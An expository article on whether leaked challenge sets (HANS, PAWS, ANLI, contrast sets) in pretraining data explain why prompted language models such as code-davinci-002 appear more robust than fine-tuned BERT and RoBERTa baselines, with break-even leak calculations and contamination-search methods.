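# Leaked challenge sets in pretraining data and the robustness of prompted language models

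## Challenge sets, prompting, fine-tuning and leaked test data

A challenge set is a group of test items that expose a known weakness of language models, such as a tendency to judge how two sentences are related by the words they share. Researchers use it alongside an ordinary test set, whose items come from the same source as the examples the model learned the task from. A high score on the ordinary set and a low score on the challenge set suggest that the model has learned a shortcut that works on most of the data it saw but fails on other data.

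Since about 2020, large language models that do a task from written instructions have often lost less accuracy on challenge sets than smaller models trained on thousands of labelled examples. One possible explanation is that instructions give a model fewer shortcuts to learn. Another is that the model had already seen the test items in training, because developers gather training text from the public web, where the challenge sets are posted. Researchers call the presence of test material in training data contamination. They don't yet know how much of the apparent robustness it explains, though they can partly measure this.

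### Natural language inference

Most of the evidence concerns one task, natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (labeled "neutral"). For example, the premise "You outwitted me" entails "Somebody outwitted me" and contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The hypothesis "You outwitted me at chess" is neutral because the premise doesn't mention how the person was outwitted.

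The usual training set is MNLI, the Multi-Genre NLI corpus. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) took premises from ten genres of written and spoken English, including government reports, travel guides and telephone calls. Crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one per label. The training portion has 392,702 pairs.

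### Four challenge sets

In MNLI, a premise usually entails a hypothesis that uses only the premise's own words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports 2,158 training examples that fit this rule and 261 that break it. A model can therefore score well by following the rule and ignoring word order. The paper introduces HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which tests whether models rely on this rule or on two narrower versions of it.

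| Heuristic | What the model wrongly assumes a premise entails | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made of its words | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

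McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it fails. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 30,000. They used only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences. Half the examples are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores exactly 50%. The four MNLI-trained models they tested came close to always giving that answer, and their accuracy on the half where the heuristics fail was below 10% in most cases.

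PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) applies the idea to another task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) started with sentences from Wikipedia and questions from the Quora Question Pairs corpus. Their program tagged each word by part of speech, marked the names of people and places, and swapped words with the same tag. It kept only the results that a language model scored as fluent. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?" Swapping mostly produces non-paraphrases, so for the Wikipedia sentences Zhang and colleagues added paraphrases by machine-translating text into German and back. The finished set has 108,463 pairs, each judged by five raters.

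After training on Quora's own question pairs, BERT, a pretrained model from Google, scored over 90% on those pairs but 33% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are true paraphrases, so BERT did little better than a program that always answers "paraphrase".

HANS and PAWS each target a weakness chosen in advance, while ANLI (Adversarial NLI) targets whatever a particular model gets wrong. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers a premise and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. The workers saw the model's answer at once and could try again, up to five times in the first round of collection and ten times in later rounds. Other people then checked the labels, and only confirmed model errors went into the development and test sets. The first round used BERT,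 the second used several copies of RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT from Facebook, and the third used RoBERTa again after training on the earlier rounds. Premises in the first two rounds came from Wikipedia, and the third round added news pages, fiction, court and debate transcripts and how-to articles.

One first-round item serves as an example below. Its premise is a Wikipedia passage about Roberto Javier Mora García, a Mexican newspaper editor, which ends by mentioning his assassination. The hypothesis is "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia." The correct label is entailment, but BERT predicted neutral, and the worker guessed that it had failed to recognise the phrase "laid waste".

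ANLI's test set consists of items that BERT or RoBERTa got wrong, so those two models' low scores are partly built in. The BERT model used as the opponent in round one scores zero on that round's test set by design. Models from other families don't start with the same disadvantage. XLNet, another pretrained model, scored 55.1% on the full ANLI test set against RoBERTa's 53.7% after training on the same labelled data, although RoBERTa was ahead on MNLI. The difference is small, and Nie and colleagues found that the errors generalised across copies of a model. Still, this selection could explain some of a prompted model's advantage on ANLI even if no test data leaked.

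Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, kept models out of the process to avoid such a bias. Experts, in most cases the people who had created the original dataset, took test items from ten existing datasets and made small edits that usually changed the correct answer. In one dataset, a model judges whether a statement supports or opposes a claim. The statement that uniforms emphasise the social divisions they ought to remove opposes the claim "Should uniforms be worn at school", but supports it when "worn" is changed to "banned". The edited items are not simply harder, since the researchers lost only between 0.4 and 6.8 points on them in the four datasets where they tested themselves, while the models lost between 4.6 and 15.2.

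### Fine-tuning, prompting and the robustness gap

All the models in these comparisons are first pretrained to predict missing or upcoming words in a large body of unlabelled text, but they differ in what happens after pretraining.

Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on labelled examples of one task. In *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues did this by adding just one output layer to the pretrained network. For NLI, that layer scores each of the three labels, and training on MNLI adjusts the weights of both the layer and the network beneath it. RoBERTa trained on MNLI in this way is a typical fine-tuned baseline.

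Prompting does not change a model's weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put the task into the input of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. For ANLI, the input gives the premise, then the hypothesis as a question, and ends with "True, False, or Neither?" The test program picks whichever of the three answers GPT-3 assigns the highest probability. A zero-shot input contains no solved examples, while a few-shot input typically contains 10 to 100, which Brown and colleagues drew at random from the task's training set.

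They also gave a reason to expect prompting to be more robust. Fine-tuning fits a large model to a narrow set of examples, including their spurious patterns. A model that works from an instruction has no such set to overfit, so it should avoid those patterns unless they also appear throughout the pretraining text. This is the main alternative explanation to leakage, though both can be true.

The dispute is over the robustness gap, which is accuracy on the ordinary test set minus accuracy on the challenge set. Gardner and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. It scored 86.1% on the original test set and 71.1% on the contrast set, a gap of 15.0 points. Suppose a prompted model scored 80% and 74% on the same sets. Its gap would be 6 points, less than half as large, but it would beat RoBERTa on the contrast set by only about 3 points. Leaked challenge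 items narrow the gap, while leaked ordinary test items, which are just as public, widen it.

Chance also affects the gap. The BoolQ contrast set has 339 edited questions, so 17 answers change accuracy by five points. Fine-tuning adds further random variation. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. The copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their accuracy on the HANS items that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A comparison against a single fine-tuned baseline may therefore reflect an unlucky run.

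### Four kinds of exposure

A "leaked" test set can mean several things, each of which would help a model quite differently. Suppose a prompted model is given the Mora García item.

The prompted model's pretraining data very probably included the premise, which comes from Wikipedia. The same is true of the fine-tuned baselines. BERT was pretrained on books and English Wikipedia, and RoBERTa on the same two sources plus news, web pages and stories. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT's training made about 40 passes over its text. GPT-3's training made 3.4 passes over Wikipedia. Training on the passage may give a model more information about Mora García and make the wording familiar. But the passage contains neither the hypothesis, which a crowd worker wrote for ANLI, nor the label. Since both kinds of model had this exposure, it is unlikely to explain a difference between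 them. Searches for overlapping text do flag such premises, and *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that public premises may account for much of the overlap it found in NLI sets. HANS is an exception because its premises were generated from templates made for the purpose.

A model could also have seen the premise and hypothesis together without the label. MNLI's makers publish its official test set in this form. This and the premise-only case both count as input-only contamination. At test time, the model would assign the whole input a higher probability. But seeing the pair without its label doesn't directly make "True" a more likely next word than "Neither", so any gain has to come indirectly, perhaps through a better representation of what "laid waste" means in that sentence.

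Most people who worry about leaks have input-and-label contamination in mind. The dataset's repository page, Facebook Research's *Adversarial NLI*, shows a sample record with a premise, a hypothesis, the letter "c" for contradiction, and the worker's explanation of why the label is right. In the same format, the Mora García record would have the letter "e" for entailment and a sentence explaining that an assassinated man must have had a killer. A model that had memorised this record could answer correctly without working out the inference, though it would still have to convert the record's "e" into the "True" that the prompt asks for. If the record appeared only once among hundreds of billions of words, the model may not have retained it in a usable form.

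Memorisation could even hurt a model's performance on contrast sets. A model that had memorised the original claim about school uniforms with its label, "against", might wrongly give the same answer for the edited claim. A leak of the original test set with its labels would then raise the ordinary score and lower the contrast score, making the model look less robust than it is.

The last possibility is task contamination, in which the model's training data did not include the Mora García item in any form but did include some of ANLI's 162,865 labelled training examples. These examples don't supply the answer to a particular test item, but they can teach the model the three-way choice, the style in which workers write when they want to trick a model, and the tricks that tend to go with each label. Fine-tuning teaches roughly the same things, and the effect can be large. When Zhang and colleagues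 added some 12,000 PAWS training pairs to BERT's fine-tuning data, its accuracy on the PAWS pairs from Quora rose from 33% to 85%. A model with such pairs in its pretraining data might get part of that benefit, and calling it "zero-shot" would conceal this.

The effect of leaked training data depends largely on which examples leaked. MNLI training examples would contain the word-overlap pattern that HANS was designed to penalize, so a prompted model that learned from them might do worse on HANS. Examples from a challenge set's own training portion would tend to raise the model's score on that set.

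### Release dates and hosting

A test set can leak only if it was online when a developer collected the training text. The dates below are those of the first papers.

| Date | Release | Pretraining text, or where the data are |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | BERT | Books and English Wikipedia |
| February 2019 | HANS | GitHub |
| April 2019 | PAWS | A Google dataset page |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | BERT's text, news from September 2016 to February 2019, web pages shared on Reddit, and stories |
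| October 2019 | ANLI | GitHub, with copies on dataset hubs |
| April 2020 | Contrast sets | The AllenNLP website |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) from 2016 to 2019, further web pages, books and Wikipedia |

BERT's pretraining data cannot contain any of the four challenge sets. RoBERTa's news text ends in the month of the HANS paper, which left little time, if any, for a leak. GPT-3's Common Crawl data overlaps with the period when HANS and PAWS were public, but it overlaps with ANLI only in its last months and ends before the contrast sets appeared. A leak into GPT-3 is therefore more plausible for HANS and PAWS than for the other two, and an account that treats all four alike will be wrong. For prompted models with later training data, timing does not rule out a leak.

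The papers' dates show only roughly when the data spread. Meta AI (2020) announced ANLI in July 2020, nine months after the paper, though Brown and colleagues had already tested GPT-3 on it by May. They had also tried to remove overlaps with the test sets they planned to use from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in place, and retraining would have cost too much. HANS and PAWS were not among those test sets, so the filter did not cover them.

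Challenge sets are often copied after release. Hugging Face and TensorFlow both run hubs from which programmers load datasets by name, and both list ANLI. Each record in the TensorFlow version contains the premise, the hypothesis and the label. How much of this ends up in a model's training data depends on the crawl. A web crawl saves pages, so it can pick up a repository's front page or a dataset description with a sample record or two without downloading the data files. A crawl of code repositories copies files and may include an entire test set with its labels. Research papers can also expose test items. Nie and colleagues printed the Mora García item in their article, with its label and the worker's explanation, so the training data of a model trained on scientific papers could include the item without including any dataset files.

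## Comparisons in which prompted models looked more robust, and how large a leak would explain them

### GPT-3 against fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa

Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable*, tested one prompted model against fine-tuned baselines on HANS, PAWS, three of the contrast sets and two other collections. The model was OpenAI's code-davinci-002, also called Codex or GPT-3.5. Si and colleagues call it GPT-3, but it is a later model than the original GPT-3 of May 2020. They chose it because it had been the most accurate model on most of the datasets they tried first.

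For HANS, each prompt contained 16 solved examples drawn at random from MNLI's training set. For PAWS, the 16 examples came from Quora Question Pairs (QQP). The fine-tuned baselines learned from all of the examples in the same two training sets. Neither kind of model got any examples from the challenge sets.

The other two collections, AdvGLUE and MRQA, test slightly different things. AdvGLUE rewords items from GLUE, a group of standard language tasks, using automatic methods designed to make models fail. People then filter the results. MRQA trains models on six reading-comprehension datasets and tests them on six others. Its score is F1, which measures the overlap between the words in the model's answer and those in the correct one.

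| Ordinary set and challenge set | Fine-tuned baseline | Code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, HANS | BERT: 86.2 to 71.4 (gap 14.8) | 77.6 to 75.3 (gap 2.3) |
| | RoBERTa: 89.1 to 77.1 (gap 12.0) | |
| QQP, PAWS | BERT: 91.3 to 40.1 (gap 51.2) | 83.5 to 73.7 (gap 9.8) |
| | RoBERTa: 89.0 to 39.5 (gap 49.5) | |
| GLUE, AdvGLUE | RoBERTa: 91.7 to 51.7 (gap 40.0) | 84.2 to 69.3 (gap 14.9) |
| | DeBERTa: 92.9 to 62.1 (gap 30.8) | |
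| BoolQ, its contrast set | RoBERTa: 86.1 to 71.1 (gap 15.0) | 85.5 to 80.0 (gap 5.5) |
| IMDB film reviews, their contrast set | BERT: 93.8 to 84.2 (gap 9.6) | 94.1 to 93.6 (gap 0.5) |
| MRQA, source and target datasets | RoBERTa: 81.6 to 62.1 (gap 19.5) | 79.8 to 77.2 (gap 2.6) |

Code-davinci-002 has the smaller gap in every row, but the rows aren't equally good evidence of robustness. On HANS it is 1.8 points less accurate than RoBERTa, and its gap is smaller only because it starts 11.5 points lower on MNLI. Part of that low start may have nothing to do with robustness, since MNLI has three labels and HANS has two. A model that mixes up "neutral" and "contradiction" loses points on MNLI but need not lose any on HANS. The BoolQ comparison is much better evidence, because the two models start almost level and code-davinci-002 finishes 8.9 points ahead on the contrast set.

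The HANS average also hides large differences between the three heuristics. On lexical-overlap items, code-davinci-002 was right 87.9% of the time when the heuristic gives the correct answer and 96.9% when it fails. The corresponding figures were 84.0% and 53.7% for subsequence items, and 87.2% and 42.2% for constituent items, where the second figure is below the 50% expected from guessing. So the model largely avoided the lexical-overlap heuristic but still followed the other two.

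On PAWS, Si and colleagues also varied the model and the number of examples. With the same kind of 16-example prompt, text-davinci-001, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, fell from 72.4% on QQP to 42.4% on PAWS, a gap of 30.0 points. Prompting a very large model is therefore not enough to produce a small gap. Text-curie-001, with 6.7 billion parameters, had a gap of only 8.0 points, smaller than code-davinci-002's. But it scored just 40.1% on QQP and 32.1% on PAWS, so it had little accuracy to lose, and its small gap isn't evidence of robustness.

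Si and colleagues do not discuss whether any test data leaked. They say they cannot tell what caused the small gaps, and list the training data as one possible cause, along with prompting, the training objective and the model's architecture. A leak is a more pressing concern with code-davinci-002 because OpenAI trained its Codex models on code as well as ordinary text, and GitHub hosts the HANS files with their labels. OpenAI has not published the model's training data, so outsiders can't check whether it contains those files.

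One AdvGLUE result is suspicious. On RTE, a small NLI dataset within GLUE, code-davinci-002's accuracy rose from 83.4% on the original items to 87.7% on the altered ones, which are meant to be harder. A leak could explain this, but so could a small or unrepresentative sample of altered items. On the other four tasks, the model's accuracy fell by 16.8 to 22.4 points.

### Other prompted models, and stronger baselines

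In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) used a measure that does not reward a model for being weak everywhere. They tested over 350 question-answering models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, served as the ordinary set, and 15 other question-answering datasets stood in for challenge sets. They plotted each model's SQuAD score against its average on the other 15 and fitted a line to the fully fine-tuned models. A model's "effective robustness" is its height above that line, or how much better it does on the other datasets than expected of a fully fine-tuned model with the same SQuAD score.

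Zero-shot and few-shot prompted models lay well above the line. The best fine-tuned model beat the best few-shot model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, yet the two did about equally well on the other datasets. On SearchQA, however, which pairs *Jeopardy!* questions with search results, only two large prompted models, GPT-J and OPT-175B, showed extra robustness.

Awadalla and colleagues note that the models' pretraining data differed, but they do not list leaked test data among their study's limitations. When they increased the number of SQuAD examples used to fine-tune GPT models from 16 to 1,024, effective robustness fell. This fall is hard to explain by a leak alone, because the pretraining data stayed the same throughout. Fine-tuning would have had to gradually erase the memorised answers or make them harder to retrieve.

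Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, scored 51.6% on HANS with no examples in the prompt, 60.0% with one and 73.2% with several. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, stayed near 50% however many examples the prompt contained.

These examples came from HANS's own training portion, which makes the test easier than the one Si and colleagues set. To keep a prompt from containing an example built from the same template as the test item, the developers allowed only examples from other templates, which they call subcases. The 73.2% comes from this stricter version. When they lifted the restriction, accuracy rose substantially as they added examples, but under the restriction, examples beyond the first few helped only the largest and most thoroughly trained model. The developers concluded that prompting does not automatically protect a model from overfitting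 to a narrow set of examples, which weakens the main alternative to the leakage explanation.

Megatron-Turing NLG scored 51.6% zero-shot on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, which suggests that it had no usable memory of the labels. But without examples, it gave the two permitted answers only about 70% of its probability on average and strongly favoured one of them, so the score may be low because the prompt failed to bring out labels the model had memorised. The developers had also removed passages from the training text that overlapped with their evaluation tasks. If that filter covered HANS, a leak is less likely here than for code-davinci-002.

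Some of the prompted models' apparent advantage comes from comparing them with older, smaller baselines. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters and examined which challenge sets are still hard for models that score at least 85% on the ordinary set. The table below compares their best result on each set with code-davinci-002's. The HANS figures for code-davinci-002 average its results on items where the heuristic works and items where it fails.

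| Challenge set | Best fine-tuned model (Gupta and colleagues) | Code-davinci-002 (Si and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 | 92.4 |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 68.9 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 | 64.7 |
| BoolQ contrast set | 79.3 | 80.0 |
| IMDB contrast set | 95.7 | 93.6 |
| PAWS (Quora) | 50.9 | 73.7 |

The comparison favors the fine-tuned models, because each row reports the best of many and the best model may differ between rows. Even so, against stronger baselines the prompted model loses nearly all of its accuracy lead on the contrast sets and falls behind on HANS, though PAWS is an exception. Better training data also helps fine-tuned models. Gupta and colleagues trained T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, on WANLI, a higher-quality NLI dataset. It scored 78.3% on WANLI's own test items, close to code-davinci-002's 77.6% on MNLI, and had no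 large drop on any part of HANS.

Prompted models had no advantage on ANLI in this period. The best fine-tuned models in Gupta and colleagues' tests scored 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6% on its three rounds without training on ANLI. On the second round, the original GPT-3 scored 34.0% with several examples in its prompt, and Megatron-Turing NLG scored 39.6%. Guessing among the three labels would score about 33%. Newer prompted models can also do poorly on sets that have been online for years. Gupta and colleagues prompted Mistral-7B, which came out in 2023, about four years after HANS and ANLI. It scored below 70% on ordinary NLI sets and failed on most of the NLI challenge sets.

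### How large a leak would have to be

Suppose that a model answers a fraction *c* of a challenge set from memory, always correctly, and works out the rest with accuracy *a*. Its observed accuracy is then

observed accuracy = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

and solving for *c* gives

*c* = (observed accuracy − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

RoBERTa scores 12.0 points lower on HANS than on MNLI. Code-davinci-002 scores 77.6% on MNLI, so if it were no more robust than RoBERTa, it would score 65.6% on HANS (*a*). Its observed score is 75.3%. The fraction of answers it would need to have memorized is therefore (0.753 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or about 28%, which is roughly 8,500 of the 30,000 HANS items.

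The same steps give the other break-even points. For AdvGLUE, the calculation treats the average over five tasks as a single test.

| Challenge set | Baseline whose gap code-davinci-002 must match | Accuracy without memory (*a*) | Fraction remembered (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | RoBERTa | 65.6% | 28% |
| HANS | BERT | 62.8% | 34% |
| BoolQ contrast set | RoBERTa | 70.5% | 32% |
| IMDB contrast set | BERT | 84.5% | 59% |
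| AdvGLUE | RoBERTa | 44.2% | 45% |
| AdvGLUE | DeBERTa | 53.4% | 34% |

These are large leaks, and smaller ones would explain much less. If code-davinci-002 had memorized 10% of HANS, its accuracy on the remaining items would be 72.6%. The leak would then account for 2.7 of the 9.7 points by which its gap is smaller than RoBERTa's.

The calculation assumes perfect recall. If the model recalled the right label for only 90% of the items it had memorised, it would need to have memorised about 40% of HANS instead of 28%. The calculation also assumes that memorised items are no easier or harder than the rest, so the model would have got many of them right anyway. The smallest leak that could explain the result is 9.7% of HANS, in the extreme case where the model would otherwise have got every memorised item wrong.

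The break-even point also depends on the assumptions that the ordinary score is uncontaminated and that equal gaps mean equal robustness. The second assumption is doubtful for HANS, where code-davinci-002's gap is small largely because its MNLI score is low. For BoolQ, the ordinary scores are nearly equal, but sampling error matters more because the contrast set has only 339 questions. A 32% leak would be about 109 of them. A sampling error of about four points either way in the model's contrast-set score would put the break-even fraction as low as about 18% or as high as about 47%.

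The scores on the separate parts of HANS limit how large a leak could be if it covered all of the templates evenly, because a model can't have memorised more items than it got right. Code-davinci-002 got only 42.2% of the constituent items right where the heuristic fails. A uniform leak of 28% is below that limit, but it would mean that the model was right on only about 20% of those constituent items that it hadn't memorised, compared with about 96% of the matching lexical-overlap items.

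Memorization would not obviously produce this difference, since the HANS files contain all thirty templates. Megatron-Turing NLG also did best on lexical-overlap items among those where the heuristic fails. With 32 examples and a correction for its preferred answer, it averaged 97.5% on these items, against 60.9% on subsequence items and 70.3% on constituent items. The two models had different training data, so they probably both did best on this group because its sentences are easier for large language models to parse.

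PAWS needs separate treatment because its two answers are not equally common. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) used a version in which 71.8% of the Quora pairs are not paraphrases, so a program that always answers "not a paraphrase" would get 71.8% right, only 1.9 points less than code-davinci-002. Applied without adjustment, the formula gives *a* = 34.0% and a required leak of about 60%, but 34.0% is a strange accuracy to expect from a model that has seen no test data.

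A prompted model could get most of the way to 73.7% by favoring "not a paraphrase", with no leak and little understanding of word order. If its accuracy without memorization were 71.8%, a leak of about 7% would explain the rest. HANS avoids this problem because exactly half of its items are entailments.

Si and colleagues report only overall accuracy on PAWS, so the scores don't show how often the model gave each answer. It can't have rejected every pair, because it scored 83.5% on QQP, where always choosing the more common answer gives about 63%. Their test with fewer examples suggests that its preference for one answer could shift. With four examples instead of 16, code-davinci-002 fell to 78.2% on QQP and rose to 80.5% on PAWS. Answering "no" more often would have roughly this effect. Both tests used the same weights, so a difference in leaked data can't explain the change. Separate accuracy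 figures for paraphrases and non-paraphrases would show how much of the PAWS result comes from the model's preference for one answer.

### When the ordinary test set leaks as well

The break-even calculation assumes that only the challenge set leaked, but MNLI and BoolQ are on the web too. Memory inflates a score by the difference between the observed accuracy and the accuracy that the model would have without it. The error in the robustness gap is then

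observed gap − clean gap = inflation on the ordinary set − inflation on the challenge set.

If the ordinary set leaked more than the challenge set, the observed gap is wider than the true one, and the model looks less robust than it is. If code-davinci-002 had memorized 20% of the MNLI items and no HANS items, its MNLI accuracy without memorization would be 72.0% instead of 77.6%. It would then score 3.3 points higher on HANS than on MNLI, instead of 2.3 points lower as in the published results.

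Equal leaks in both sets would still shrink the gap between them. If the model memorized the same fraction *c* of each, the observed gap would be (1 − *c*) times the gap without leakage, so a 10% leak in both would shrink a gap of 12.0 points to 10.8. Shrinking it to 2.3 would take an 81% leak in both, but code-davinci-002 answered only 75.3% of HANS correctly, so it can't have memorized 81% of it. Leakage can therefore explain the whole HANS result only if the model memorized much more of HANS than of MNLI.

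If the model had also memorized 10% of MNLI, the ordinary set, the share of HANS it must have memorized for leakage to explain its apparent robustness would rise from 28% to about 33%. The actual leak rates of ordinary sets such as RTE therefore matter as much to this argument as those of the challenge sets.

On contrast sets the error can be larger still, because memorised answers to the original items can also lower a model's score on the edited ones. Leakage can distort effective robustness too. If a prompted model remembered part of SQuAD, Awadalla and colleagues' method would compare it with fine-tuned models that are more accurate than it would be without the leak, and would therefore underestimate its advantage.

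### Whether the baselines had seen the challenge sets

A leak would give the prompted model an advantage only if the fine-tuned baselines had not also been trained on HANS and PAWS. BERT is older than all four challenge sets, so its pretraining data can't have contained them.

The dates make a leak unlikely for RoBERTa but do not exclude it. RoBERTa's higher score on HANS is little reason to suspect one, because the difference has other possible explanations. In the survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) report that the smaller version of RoBERTa beats the smaller version of BERT by around 20 points on HANS. They suggest that the models' different pretraining objectives could explain the gap. RoBERTa also trained on much more text, which could have contributed.

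Replacing RoBERTa with BERT makes little difference to the main comparison. In Si and colleagues' results, the larger versions of the two models have gaps of 14.8 and 12.0 points on HANS and 51.2 and 49.5 points on PAWS. If RoBERTa did see some of the test items, its measured gap is too small, and the comparison underestimates the prompted model's advantage over it.

BERT and RoBERTa had another kind of exposure on PAWS, because its Quora pairs are word-swapped questions from QQP, the corpus on which these baselines were fine-tuned. They may therefore have seen many of the original questions, though not the swapped versions. This probably didn't help them, because QQP pairs that share most of their words are usually paraphrases, a pattern that doesn't hold in PAWS.

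ANLI's test items were selected because BERT or RoBERTa got them wrong. This lowers those models' scores, and the break-even formula would wrongly attribute the resulting gap to memorization by the prompted model. A fairer comparison would use fine-tuned models that weren't used to collect the items, although Gupta and colleagues found that such models still do badly on ANLI when fine-tuned on other NLI datasets.

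BERT's one clear advantage as a baseline is that it came out before HANS and PAWS. Several of the models that Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned came out years after both sets, and their pretraining data may contain either one. These newer models are better comparisons for a modern prompted model in size and quality, but their scores can't show how well a model does without exposure to the sets.

### Prompting and fine-tuning the same model

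Mosbach and colleagues objected that comparisons like Si and colleagues' change too many things at once. They say GPT-3 has 500 times as many parameters as the larger RoBERTa. GPT-3 also learned the task from 16 examples, while RoBERTa had a full training set, and the two models had different pretraining data. Any of these differences could affect robustness.

To remove the differences, Mosbach and colleagues used seven models from OPT, Meta's family of open language models. The models ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters and were all pretrained on the same data. They tested each model both with 16 labelled examples in the prompt and after fine-tuning on 16 examples, repeating this with ten random draws. The examples came from RTE or from MNLI without its neutral items, and the challenge set was the lexical-overlap part of HANS. Both methods started from the same weights, so any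 HANS items in OPT's pretraining data were equally available to both.

Mosbach and colleagues found no general advantage for prompting. With MNLI examples, the prompted and fine-tuned versions of the 30-billion-parameter model had the same average accuracy on HANS. With RTE examples, the prompted version was 2 points ahead. At 13 billion parameters, the fine-tuned version led by 8 points with MNLI examples and by 11 with RTE examples. Prompting was clearly ahead only when they compared a large prompted model with a much smaller fine-tuned one, as Si and colleagues had done.

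The fine-tuned scores depend on when training stops. In the results above, Mosbach and colleagues kept the version of each model that did best on the ordinary set. When they kept the version that did best on HANS instead, fine-tuning led at 30 billion parameters too, by 10 points with MNLI examples and 6 with RTE examples. This method favors fine-tuning because it selects the version using the challenge set itself, although they found that 50 HANS items were enough for the selection.

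Prompted OPT was not especially robust either. The largest model averaged 71.4% on MNLI and 56.7% on the HANS items, a gap of 14.7 points. Only four of its ten draws generalised well, and the best reached 72.3%. Results were similar for a second model family, Pythia, with fine-tuning significantly ahead of prompting on HANS at most sizes. The PAWS test was uninformative because, even on QQP, most OPT models did no better than always giving the more common answer.

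Awadalla and colleagues had found the opposite for question answering, where prompted models were more robust and fine-tuning on more examples made GPT models less robust. The two studies used different tasks, and Mosbach and colleagues point out that the earlier one did not fine-tune models above 1.5 billion parameters. When they fine-tuned on more examples themselves, HANS scores stayed low for the smallest models but improved for the larger ones.

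If prompting itself adds little robustness, code-davinci-002's small gaps more likely come from the model than from the method. The model's size, extra training or pretraining data could explain them, and leaked test items are only one possibility. The finding therefore makes a leak somewhat more plausible by weakening a rival explanation, but it is not direct evidence that a leak occurred.

Because both methods start from the same weights, they have the same memorised material to draw on, but one may bring out more of it than the other. A prompt that closely resembles the form in which an item appeared on a web page might trigger recall that a fine-tuned model no longer shows, because fine-tuning has changed the weights. Fine-tuning could instead bring out more, by teaching the model to turn a stored "non-entailment" into the "No" that counts as correct on the test. If both methods brought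 out leaked answers equally well, both would score too high on HANS, and the comparison between them would still look fair. Mosbach and colleagues did not test for leakage, and separating these cases takes items that neither version of the model can have seen, such as tasks invented for the purpose.

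## Searches of open pretraining data

When a developer has published its training text, researchers can search it for leaked test items. They index the text, turn each test item into a query, and report the percentage of items they find. That percentage depends heavily on what they count as a match.

### What counts as a match

The simplest method is to search for a complete field, such as an NLI premise or hypothesis, word for word. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) did this for C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, ignoring capitals and punctuation and counting each field separately. C4 is a cleaned collection of web pages that Common Crawl gathered in April 2019, and Google used it to train its T5 models. It contained 15.2% of the premises and 14.2% of the hypotheses in MNLI's test set.

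Many MNLI premises come from published text that was on the web anyway, and a hypothesis can be so short and ordinary that someone else happened to write the same sentence. Those figures therefore don't mean that C4 contains a seventh of MNLI. The origin of a field makes a large difference in QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a Wikipedia sentence answers a question. Dodge and colleagues found 53.6% of its sentences in C4 but only 1.8% of its questions.

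A second kind of rule looks for n-gram overlap. This catches an item that sits inside a longer passage or has lost a few words at one end. The length of the run varies. Brown and colleagues used between 8 and 13 words for GPT-3. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, list the rules of other developers: Google counted an item as contaminated for its PaLM model if 70% of the item's 8-word runs occurred in the training data, and OpenAI looked for 50 matching characters for GPT-4. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, turned the 50-character rule into a score. They cut each item into overlapping 50-character pieces, starting a new piece at every word, and computed

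η = pieces found in the corpus / all pieces of the item.

An item with η below 20% is "clean", one with 80% or more is "dirty", and anything between is "suspicious".

The rules work badly on these challenge sets. The Mora García item's hypothesis has nine words, so a 13-word match can only come from its premise, a Wikipedia passage. The 13-word rule would therefore flag the item in any corpus that includes Wikipedia. In HANS, a sentence such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" has five words, too few for even an 8-word match. A search for long runs could miss a complete copy of HANS unless it joined premise and hypothesis into one string in the same way as the copied file.

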